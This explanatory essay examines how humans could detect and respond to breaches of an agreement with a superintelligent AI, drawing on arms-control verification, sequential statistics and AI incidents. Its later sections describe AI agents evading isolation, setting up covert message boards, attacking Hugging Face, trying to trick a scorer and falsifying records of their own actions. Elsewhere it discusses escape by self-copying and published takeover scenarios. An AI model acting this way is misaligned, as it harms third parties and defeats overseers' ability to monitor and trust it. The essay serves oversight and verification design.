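Within the window, somebody must notice the sign, work out what happened and who did it, decide what to do, and carry out the response. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, describes almost the same sequence for arms treaties: monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. Woolf calls evaluation more political than technical, so better satellites do not speed it up.

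Suppose a hidden copy would need 30 days to spread so widely that nobody could remove it. The judge sees the electricity readings once a week, so up to 7 days pass before he notices anything. Engineers need 10 days to inspect the cooling plant and the customer records, a committee needs 5 to decide, and the owner needs 3 to disconnect the machines. The total is up to 25 days. If the committee asks for a second ten-day inspection, the total rises to 35, and the owner disconnects the machines five days too late. Counting backwards from the deadline is safer. The decision and the disconnection together take 8 days, so the investigation must end by day 22, whatever the engineers have found by then.

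A delay at one stage can cancel the time saved at the others. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of medium range. According to *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, the United States began to suspect a Russian violation in 2013, raised it privately, and accused Russia publicly in 2014. By then the treaty no longer provided for inspections, and RUSI argues that Moscow could therefore deny the violation long enough to finish developing the banned missile and deploy it. Inspections would probably have strengthened the American finding, but Washington reached that finding in 2014 and did not leave the treaty until 2019, so most of the delay came afterwards.

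### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence that they would detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the danger. The standard did not require them to detect small violations, but detecting a large one too late would not meet it.

The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper that Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman wrote for a mock Senate hearing in Ohio, shows how supporters applied the standard at the time. They reasoned that a new Soviet strategic weapon would go through development, testing, production and deployment, which would take at least ten years in all. Even if American monitors had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing each stage, they would miss all four only about 6 per cent of the time.

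That figure counts a discovery at the last stage as a success. On the same assumptions, the monitors would first notice the weapon in development half the time, in testing a quarter of the time, in production an eighth and at deployment a sixteenth. Early discoveries leave years to respond, but late ones leave much less time. The calculation also assumes the four chances are independent, although a government that is good at hiding its factories may be good at hiding its test sites too.

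Reagan's officials considered "adequate" verification too lax. They believed that Moscow would break terms even when it gained no military advantage, and that the United States would suffer politically if it seemed to tolerate this. Their new standard, "effective", also required monitors to detect violations that called only for a political response. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* welcomed the new standard as stricter and associated it with on-site inspection.

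In practice the two standards were hard to tell apart. When Paul Nitze defended the INF Treaty before the Senate in 1988, he offered "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviets could not keep a militarily meaningful force without the Americans getting some indication of it. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) summarises his definition as detecting cheating in time to respond before the cheater gains a strategic advantage, which is close to the standard of the 1970s.

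Neither standard measured whether the government would use the time. Woolf notes that many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected the United States to detect Soviet violations and then do nothing, because it lacked either the weapons or the will. The Krasnoyarsk radar case partly supports their view, since Reagan's government found the violation with years left to respond and spent most of that time arguing.

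How much cheating a monitor can safely miss depends on what the violator could do with it. In a speech published by the New Paradigms Forum, a security-policy website, the speaker makes this point about what he or she calls the "Baker-Nitze test". When the superpowers had 30,000 warheads each, the speaker argues, they could perhaps tolerate modest errors in verification, but a state with no nuclear weapons changes its position completely if it hides enough material for one. A hidden copy of a superintelligence would be more like that first bomb than like one more warhead in a large arsenal, so a human–AI agreement would have to allow less error in verification.

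### One month, three months, one year

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines "in time" in numbers. It starts with conversion time, which is how long a government would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. It then sets a timeliness goal for each kind of material, which determines how often inspectors check that nobody has suddenly removed a large amount. The goals below come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary. The 2022 edition keeps the same conversion times.

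| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

According to the glossary, detection time should roughly match conversion time. But for metal, the detection goal is about three times as long as the conversion time. A government that removed plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the bomb's core before the inspectors returned. Even where the two times match, detection takes up the whole period, leaving no time to decide or respond.

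The definitions leave some slack. Conversion time excludes the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. It also assumes that the government has already built the secret plants it needs, rehearsed the process and finished every other part of the bomb, which will often be untrue. The agency accepts longer intervals in states where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity. A missed goal means only that inspectors did not do all the planned checks, which is not in itself evidence of diversion, as FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, points out.

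The goals also apply only to material that inspectors know about. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the agency's older system repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities. Iraq came close to building a weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and more frequent visits to those sites would not have helped. All the programmes that the inspectors missed were discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb, and Baker found no known major failure under the stronger rules that followed.

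The agency's pessimistic assumption is worth adopting. The agency measures the window as if the accused had already done everything except the step that inspectors can watch. For the term on copying, the judge would assume that the superintelligence had already found a host for its copy and a way to pay for the electricity, so that only the copying and spreading remained.

### When to stop collecting evidence

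A judge who knows the length of the window must still decide when there is enough evidence. Running an ordinary statistical test each week and accusing at the first alarm produces far too many false accusations. If the test has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the judge repeats it as the data accumulate, an innocent party has about a 14 per cent chance of at least one alarm by the fifth test.

Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, solved this problem during the Second World War, when the American armed forces wanted to test munitions without firing more rounds than necessary. In his method, sequential testing, the tester multiplies the likelihood ratios together as evidence arrives and stops when the product reaches a bound chosen beforehand. If the bound is *A* and the party is innocent, the probability that the product reaches it is at most 1/*A*, however long the test goes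 on.

The proof starts with every sequence of observations that would bring the ratio to 100 for the first time. Each is at least 100 times as probable under a breach as under compliance. Their total probability under a breach is at most 1, so their total probability under compliance is at most 1/100.

Suppose the judge gets one new electricity reading a week from the unlisted data centre. A high reading appears in 90 per cent of weeks if a copy is running and in 30 per cent if not, so it has a likelihood ratio of 3. The first reading had a ratio of 18, but later ones are weaker evidence because a forgotten customer who used extra power last week will probably use it again. If every new reading is high, the combined ratio, starting from 1, goes 3, 9, 27, 81, 243 and passes 100 in the fifth week. A judge who accuses only when the ratio passes 100 has at most a 1 per cent chance of accusing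 an innocent party.

If the window is only two weeks, the ratio gets no higher than 9. The judge can still accuse at 9, but the guaranteed limit on the chance of accusing an innocent party rises to 1/9, or about 11 per cent. With these figures, an innocent data centre would show two high readings in a row 9 per cent of the time. If the agreement produced ten unrelated suspicions a year, a threshold of 9 would allow about one false accusation a year, and a threshold of 100 about one every ten years.

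Five weeks is also the fastest case. If a copy really was running, a tenth of weeks would still give a normal reading, which has a ratio of 0.1/0.7, or one seventh. Allowing for those setbacks, the test would take between six and seven weeks on average to reach 100.

Wald's method also has a lower bound, at which the judge drops the suspicion. Without it, the accused would remain under suspicion indefinitely. By the same proof, the ratio for a guilty party falls to 1/20 with probability at most 1 in 20. Two normal readings at the start would bring the ratio to 1/49 and clear the data centre.

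The guarantee, like the IAEA's false-alarm rate, does not give the probability of guilt. A judge who thought guilt 1 per cent likely and then saw five high readings would be only about 71 per cent sure of it. The guarantee also fails if the ratios are wrong. A seismologist who applied the Nevada formula to lawful Soviet tests could have exceeded any bound by waiting for enough explosions.

Better monitoring can make up for a short window. To reach 100 in two weeks, the judge needs a combined ratio of 10 a week. Three instruments with a ratio of 3 each would give 27 a week and pass 100 on the second reading, provided no common fault affects them all.

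When the window closes before the ratio reaches either bound, the judge still has to choose, using the threshold formula. The threshold rises as he waits, because a later response prevents less harm. The table below uses the first case from the threshold calculation, in which an immediate response would prevent 80 per cent of the harm. The judge starts at 15 per cent and sees a high reading every week. Each week of delay reduces the preventable share by 10 percentage points in the slow case and 30 in the fast case.

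| Weeks waited | Probability of breach | Threshold, slow case | Threshold, fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 35% | 33% | 43% |
| 2 | 62% | 38% | 75% |
| 3 | 83% | 43% | 150% |

In the slow case the judge should respond after one week, but in the fast case he should never respond, even though he is 83 per cent sure of a breach by the third week. He weighed the evidence correctly, but it arrived too slowly for a breach that fast. He needed to have more instruments or a faster response in place before the first alarm.

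### When neither step can be undone

The calculation so far leaves out what the judge might learn by waiting. Two economics papers from 1974, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and one by Claude Henry, showed that this omission can be serious when a step is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher considered the development of natural areas. Suppose that logging a forest is worth 10, and that keeping it will turn out to be worth either 18 or nothing, with equal chances. Keeping it is worth 9 on average, so logging looks better. But if the owner will know the answer in a year, and a year's delay lowers the value of logging by 1, he can wait, then keep the forest if it is worth 18 and log it for 9 if it is not. That plan is worth 13.5 on average. Henry showed that people who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible step too often.

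The same reasoning applies to an accusation that would end an agreement for good. Keep the symbols from the threshold formula, and suppose an inspection would settle the question in a week. Let *e*′ be the share of the loss that a response would still prevent by then. If the judge waits, he responds only to a real breach, at an expected cost of *p*[*R* + (1 − *e*′)*L*]. Comparing this with the cost of responding now, he should wait if:

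*p*(*e* − *e*′)*L* < (1 − *p*)(*R* + *F*)

The left side is the expected harm from a week's delay, and the right side is the expected harm from responding to a breach that never happened.

With the figures from the first case, a judge who is 40 per cent sure has passed the 30 per cent threshold. But the right side is 18, so he should still wait for the inspection unless the delay would reduce the preventable share by more than 45 percentage points. If he is 70 per cent sure, the right side falls to 9, and he should wait only if the delay would reduce the share by less than about 13 points.

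Irreversibility can be a reason to wait or a reason not to, because an unanswered breach and a false accusation can both do permanent harm. Suppose the judge is 70 per cent sure of a breach that would do 10,000 units of irreparable harm if unanswered. If a false accusation would do only 20 units of harm, he should respond at once, since a delay that reduced the preventable share of the breach's harm by even one percentage point would do more expected harm than the risk of responding needlessly. If a false accusation would cause a permanent rupture as bad as the breach, he can wait as long as the delay reduces that share by less than about 43 percentage points. Someone who cites only the permanence of the breach, or only that of the rupture, leaves out half of the comparison.

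A reversible step that causes little disruption can remove the conflict. If disconnecting the data centre's network cable for a week would stop a copy from spreading, the share of the harm that could still be prevented would not fall during the inspection, and the judge would have good reason to wait. Both parties would need to have accepted a rule for disconnecting the cable beforehand, because otherwise doing so would itself be an accusation.

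A suspected violator, unlike the economists' forest, can try to influence what the judge learns. One who wants delay can offer a partial explanation or promise documents next month, and each offer makes waiting look worthwhile again. RUSI's account of the INF dispute describes something like this. When deciding whether to wait, a judge should therefore count only information he can get without the accused's help. Before he hears the first explanation, he should also set a date to stop waiting.

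### How long the window might be

The known windows differ greatly. In 1988 the Krasnoyarsk radar was still three to four years from operating. Milburn and Watman's ten years for a new strategic weapon is an estimate, though American monitors had watched several such programmes from start to finish. The IAEA's conversion times, from a week to a year, are technical estimates based on the chemistry and metalworking involved, not on how long a government actually took after a theft.

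Published measurements for present AI systems mostly cover how long investigators needed, and that time has to be weighed against the window. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. The model had sent requests faster than any human team could, and Anthropic took ten days after detecting the activity to map its extent. OpenAI needed about a week to trace the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. Investigating a superintelligence might take longer, because in both of these cases the investigators had the records of the system under suspicion and no reason to think that it had altered them.

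Some openly published models occupy about a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, so a copy would take about 13 minutes to leave a data centre over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Nobody outside the companies knows the size of the largest models, and a superintelligence might be larger or smaller. But if the breach is complete once the copy has reached a computer that nobody can find, weekly electricity readings are far too slow to help stop it.

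In published stories about AI takeover, the time available to respond ranges from years to none. Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes people gradually losing control over institutions that AI systems run, with the trouble visible for years. In *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, researchers find signs in the autumn of 2027 that their most capable system is working against them, and a committee votes on whether to keep using it. In one of the two endings, the committee carries on and AI systems kill almost everyone in mid-2030. That is more than two and a half years after the first evidence, but any real chance to respond has probably gone long before then. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes a system that gives no sign of hostility until everyone dies at the same moment, which would leave no time to respond.

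All of these timings are conjecture, chosen to be plausible or to illustrate an argument, and the three stories disagree by years, so averaging them would not give a useful estimate. They are still useful for testing a plan. A procedure that takes 25 days would work in Christiano's scenario, might work in Kokotajlo's if it started at the first signs, and would fail in Yudkowsky's however well the judge ran it.

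### Making the window longer

The parties can choose terms that give them more time to decide, as the ABM Treaty's drafters did when they restricted large radars, which were slow to build. A human–AI agreement could likewise limit whichever step the AI system could not speed up.

For copying, that step might be the transfer out of the data centre. If the agreement capped all outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, a one-terabyte copy would need more than nine days to leave instead of 13 minutes. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed upload limits of this kind in 2024 to protect against model theft, and Anthropic said it was using an early version when it released Claude Opus 4. A breach of the cap would be a much clearer sign than an electricity reading because it has fewer innocent causes. The cap would not stop someone from carrying a copy out on a disk, and a system able to compress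 itself tenfold would need only about a day to leave.

Monitoring can be slow for reasons that better engineering can't remove. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines how governments could check one another's compliance with rules on AI. It separates four moments: when a party applies a rule, when it commits itself to a record of what it did, when the other side can check that record, and when enforcement follows. The checking side usually wants short gaps between these moments, so that a violator has less time to act. The inspected side often wants longer gaps, because old records reveal fewer secrets. The two sides therefore have to negotiate the gaps, and people who accept a three-month delay before they can read the records can't use them to detect a violation any sooner.

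They also judge that governments could not currently verify an agreement to detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing, but might be able to after five years of serious effort. Their study concerns agreements between states, where each side could build its own monitoring equipment and faced human opponents of roughly equal ability. Both assumptions would be too optimistic for an agreement with a superintelligence. If the parties cannot make the window longer than the time the humans need, the agreement should not cover whatever that term was meant to protect, because any finding would come too late.

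## Who makes the finding and how the accused is heard

A timely finding does little good if only the accuser believes it. Suppose the government that signed the agreement announces that a hidden copy is running in the unlisted data centre, and the AI system denies it. Other governments, whose hospitals and power grids may rely on the system, must then decide whether to join the response. They will ask who examined the evidence, what the examiner stood to gain, and whether anyone considered the system's explanation.

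The parties could leave the finding to the injured side, to a commission with members from both sides, to an international inspectorate, or to outside investigators.

### The injured party judges alone

A government that judges a suspected violation itself needs nobody's permission, can use intelligence it would never show a foreign committee, and can move quickly. The United States reported the Krasnoyarsk radar to Congress six months after its analysts identified it, and nobody could veto the report.

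Such findings often persuade no one else, and the usual sign of this is a growing list of charges with few consequences. By early 1985 the Reagan administration had accused Moscow of 14 violations, which it rated from certain to questionable. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that the Pentagon had not yet decided to ask for money to offset any of them.

An outsider who cannot see the evidence can judge an accusation only by the accuser's record. Suppose one government makes an accusation in 80 per cent of real breaches and in 4 per cent of innocent cases that look suspicious. Its accusation has a likelihood ratio of 20, and raises an outsider's estimate of the probability of a breach from 10 per cent to about 69 per cent. Another government accuses in just as many real breaches but also in 40 per cent of the innocent cases. Its accusation has a ratio of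 2, and raises the same estimate only to about 18 per cent. Publishing the evidence would let outsiders weigh it directly, whatever they thought of the accuser, and would let the accused respond to it.

By 2001 the United States had a poor record of convincing other governments of its accusations. Besides yellow rain, Roberts cites the Clinton administration's failure to persuade them that Iran had secret weapons programmes, or that a pharmaceutical plant the United States bombed in Sudan had made weapons.

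A recent charge against China met similar doubts. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a small nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also accused China of hiding its tests by "decoupling", or muffling the shock, usually by exploding the device in a large cavity. China denied the charge. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion. The organisation later confirmed that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the level of about 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can reliably recognise a test, and the organisation said it could not determine their cause from these data alone.

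That reply does not clear China, because a weak signal could come from a muffled test as well as from a small earthquake, and the American government may have had other evidence that it did not publish. An inspection of the suspected site could have tested the charge, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

### A commission of both sides

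The ABM Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union a Standing Consultative Commission to handle questions about compliance, including situations that either side might consider ambiguous. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, explained its work to senators in a secret hearing, later published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it liked. The American side could raise a question when its intelligence staff thought something questionable might have happened, and the Soviet side then supplied whatever information it chose. The commission was in its sixteenth session when Buchheim testified.

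Neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. Buchheim admitted that this conflicted with the American preference for openness, but he believed it had made the exchanges more candid. Confidentiality also let a government ask a question on weak evidence without accusing anyone. The commissioners also wrote rules before disputes arose, including detailed procedures in 1974 for dismantling old weapons.

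Outsiders could not read the commission's proceedings, so they had little basis for judging whether it had settled a question or dropped it unresolved. The Carter administration said that, for each activity it had raised, either the Soviets had stopped or later information had removed the concern. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense under Reagan, said the Carter administration had simply accepted the violations.

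A commission with two equal sides also cannot reach a finding that one of them rejects. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press clipping in the CIA's files, reports that General Richard Ellis, then the American commissioner, asked his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, to halt construction of the Krasnoyarsk radar until they had resolved the dispute. Starodubov refused and called the charge groundless. In a case like this, the same item returning to the agenda is the sign of failure. The *SCC-XXIX Decision Document*, an American planning paper for the commission's twenty-ninth session, lists the radar again alongside other old complaints. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan complained that extensive exchanges in the commission and elsewhere had failed to correct the violations.

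The governments were partly to blame. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, argues that the Reagan administration played down the commission in its first term, and that public allegations of cheating made useful discussion there harder. Quiet diplomacy could still work. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, by 1988 the Soviets had fixed some problems that American diplomats had raised under the INF Treaty, without admitting that they had broken any rule.

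A human–AI agreement could use a commission of this kind for doubts about the meaning of a term or for suspicious signs that probably have an innocent cause. The AI system could explain itself there before it was publicly accused. But a guilty system could use the discussion to stall, so the agreement should set a deadline after which an unresolved question passes to another judge.

### Inspectors and boards that vote

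International inspectors have expert staff and belong to neither side. Some organisations separate establishing the facts from assigning blame. In 2014 the chemical-weapons inspectorate set up a fact-finding mission to investigate alleged attacks in Syria. The mission could determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. That limit made it easier for a suspect government to admit the mission. A separate body, run jointly by the inspectorate and the United Nations, named the users until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The next year the inspectorate's member states voted 82 to 24 to let it identify the users itself.

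The investigation of the attack on Douma, Syria, where chlorine gas killed 43 people on 7 April 2018, shows how this can go wrong. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian facilities on 14 April, the day the inspectors arrived in Damascus and a week before they reached the site. The fact-finding mission reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the attackers had used a toxic chemical, but the inspectorate did not name the Syrian air force as the attacker until January 2023. In the meantime, leaked documents showed that two staff members had disputed parts of the work, and Russia used their objections to attack the whole investigation. The later team had more evidence and tested the main objection, that somebody had placed the gas cylinders by hand, so its finding is much stronger than it looks from the leaks. The inspectorate could have avoided some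 of the damage by publishing the disagreement and its answer in the first report.

IAEA inspectors report to a director general, but a board of 35 governments decides whether a state has broken its obligations. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Two weeks earlier, the director general had linked three of those sites to a secret programme that ended in the early 2000s, and reported that the agency had no credible indication that a programme of that kind was continuing.

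Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Israel had been planning the attack for months, so the vote was probably not the cause, but Iranian officials accused the agency of supplying a pretext. Rafael Grossi, the director general, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Iran suspended cooperation in early July, and the inspectors could no longer check about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

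The vote gave the finding more legitimacy than any single accuser could have. But many people took it to mean that Iran was building a bomb, when the board had found only that Iran had failed to account for old material. The agency could have stated this limit in the same sentence as the finding.

### Iraq and the burden of proof

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and to show inspectors that it had. Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years. On 8 November 2002 the Council voted 15 to 0 for Resolution 1441, which declared Iraq in material breach and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had 30 days to submit a complete declaration of its programmes. False statements or omissions in the declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach.

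The burden of proof was therefore on the accused, and for good reason, since Iraq had lied before and only Iraq knew what it had done with its weapons. South Africa had shown that an honest government could meet such a burden. In 1993 it announced that it had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs, then opened its records to the IAEA.

A state can fail to account for its weapons because it no longer has them or the records of their destruction. Hans Blix, the chief weapons inspector, told the Council in January 2003 that Iraq still did not seem genuinely to accept disarmament and had not accounted for thousands of chemical bombs. In February he warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but American and British officials jumped to that conclusion. Their secret evidence included an account of mobile biological laboratories from an Iraqi defector, whom Council members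 had no chance to question and who later admitted that he had made it up.

Iraq's evasion was weak evidence that it was hiding weapons. Suppose a government hiding weapons would be evasive 95 per cent of the time, and one with Iraq's history but no weapons would be evasive 60 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, which raises an even chance of hidden weapons to only about 61 per cent.

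The inspections should have moved the estimate the other way. In less than four months, the inspectors made more than 700 visits, and Blix later said that none of the places the intelligence agencies had suggested held weapons of mass destruction. Suppose each good tip had a 30 per cent chance of leading to the weapons if they existed. The chance that ten independent tips would all fail is then about 3 per cent, so a judge who began 90 per cent sure that the weapons existed should have ended about 20 per cent sure. If the tips all came from the same unreliable sources, their failure would be weaker evidence against the weapons, but there would also have been less reason to be 90 per cent sure at the start.

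The resolution did not specify who would decide whether Iraq had committed a further breach. It required the Council to meet and consider any report of one, but the Council never found that one had occurred. The British attorney general asked Prime Minister Tony Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further material breaches, and Blair did. In 2016 the Iraq Inquiry, an official British investigation, found that the precise basis for his decision was unclear. British forces joined the American invasion on 20 March 2003, so one party to the dispute had in effect made the finding.

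American-led search teams found no stockpiles. Charles Duelfer's 2004 report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Saddam Hussein told an FBI interrogator that he had feared exposing Iraq's weakness to Iran more than he feared the American reaction. In a 2020 article in *International Security*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that admitting past cheating might also have brought punishment instead of relief, and that Iraqi officials were afraid to tell inspectors, or Saddam, what had happened.

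An AI system might also have an innocent reason for silence, such as a duty to protect a customer's data. The agreement could treat a failure to explain as a separate breach with a modest response, such as closer monitoring. The judge could then enforce the duty to explain without treating silence as proof of a hidden copy.

### Outside investigators: the Hugging Face case

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case so far in which outsiders investigated misconduct by AI systems. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to leave one another messages and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the company's account, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) adds some of the later dates.

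| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident over damage to an internal service, and its repairs wipe the board |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents rebuild the board and attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its data |
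| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits it publicly |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes its technical report, and the outside investigators agree terms with OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports |

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events and knew that an AI agent system had carried them out, but not which model was behind it. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The records that identified the model were at OpenAI. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have learned which model it was.

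Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI also missed several earlier warnings and failed to act on others. According to OpenAI, the people who handled the July incident did not know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May.

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI for six days without pay. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

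The investigators depended on OpenAI for their evidence, so they checked whether it was complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. They went back to OpenAI twice, and the final set held about 1,300 transcripts, most of them found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. This kind of random sampling would be useful to any judge who relies on the accused party's records.

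The investigators were less certain about the agents' purpose. Early accounts, including Fortune's (2026) on 29 July, said the agents were searching for answers to the test. By then, Hugging Face's chief executive had said that he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI. In its August account, OpenAI still called attempts to look up solutions a "primary driver". Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. These agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but thought the scorer would also check how they had got them. Roughly 30 per cent of the agents seemed mainly to want solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

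The two August accounts are closer than those phrases suggest, since OpenAI also said that many agents carried on for days after they had the answers, and that its scorer never checked their method, so the attack gained them nothing. The difference affects prevention, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that one published account softened its firm wording about an answer key, and argues that dated corrections are valuable because they record what an organisation knew at each point.

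OpenAI, the accused company, set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates and could remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators could say whether a removal affected their conclusions. The agreed questions excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of its own investigation. The investigators also could not run the main model. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires the ability to run the model, to try to reproduce the behaviour, and to search the training data for earlier incidents.

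### What an AI system's own explanation is worth

Nobody outside OpenAI could question the main model, and OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators had only the accused's records, mostly the text that the agents wrote while working out what to do. This text was useful because the agents had not written it for a judge. Some wrote that the attack was outside their task or that they had no authority to carry it out, then joined it. An honest agent would rarely write that while doing permitted work, so it is strong evidence that the agent had noticed the limit.

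Text that the agents wrote for other readers was less reliable. Some wrote descriptions that made harmful uploads look like routine tests. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions to fool the scorer, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsified entries that the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they could not rule out better ones that they had missed. They had also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the material, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

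The agents seemed to have no interest in altering their written reasoning, which made it the better source, but such reasoning can still leave things out. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, gave models hints to the answers of test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned this only 25 per cent of the time. A system that knows a judge will read its reasoning also has a motive to tailor it to the judge.

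A superintelligence would deny a breach whether or not it had committed one, so its denial alone would be worth almost nothing as evidence. A confession may also be unreliable, because present models often agree with whatever a questioner suggests. The judge should test the claims in any explanation. If the system says that an unrecorded customer used the electricity, for example, the judge can ask for the customer's name and check the bills. An offer of access that would expose a guilty party is evidence of compliance, as the Soviet invitation to measure a nuclear test was. The judge should ask for the explanation before revealing the evidence, so that the system cannot fit its story to what the judge already knows. The judge should then show the system enough of the evidence for it to point out mistakes.

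### What became of the embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company with about the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he would match the commitment. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Evaluators who already worked inside a company could start investigating a suspected breach within hours, without first negotiating for records.

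Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two firms already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

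METR's arrangement, which Anthropic announced in October, is closer to the promise. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR researchers received company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that Anthropic defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

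OpenAI has not gone as far. In early October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the evaluators will lose some of their best sources, whatever their contracts allow.

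On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. METR's project focuses on one large training run, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The agreements are still better than letting the company alone decide what outsiders learn, and OpenAI calls them a first phase.

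Even with full access, evaluators could not reliably predict what a system will do next. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a Redwood researcher described how hard it is to know whether test results hold outside the test. Deciding whether a breach has already happened is easier, if evaluators can get the records and publish what they find.

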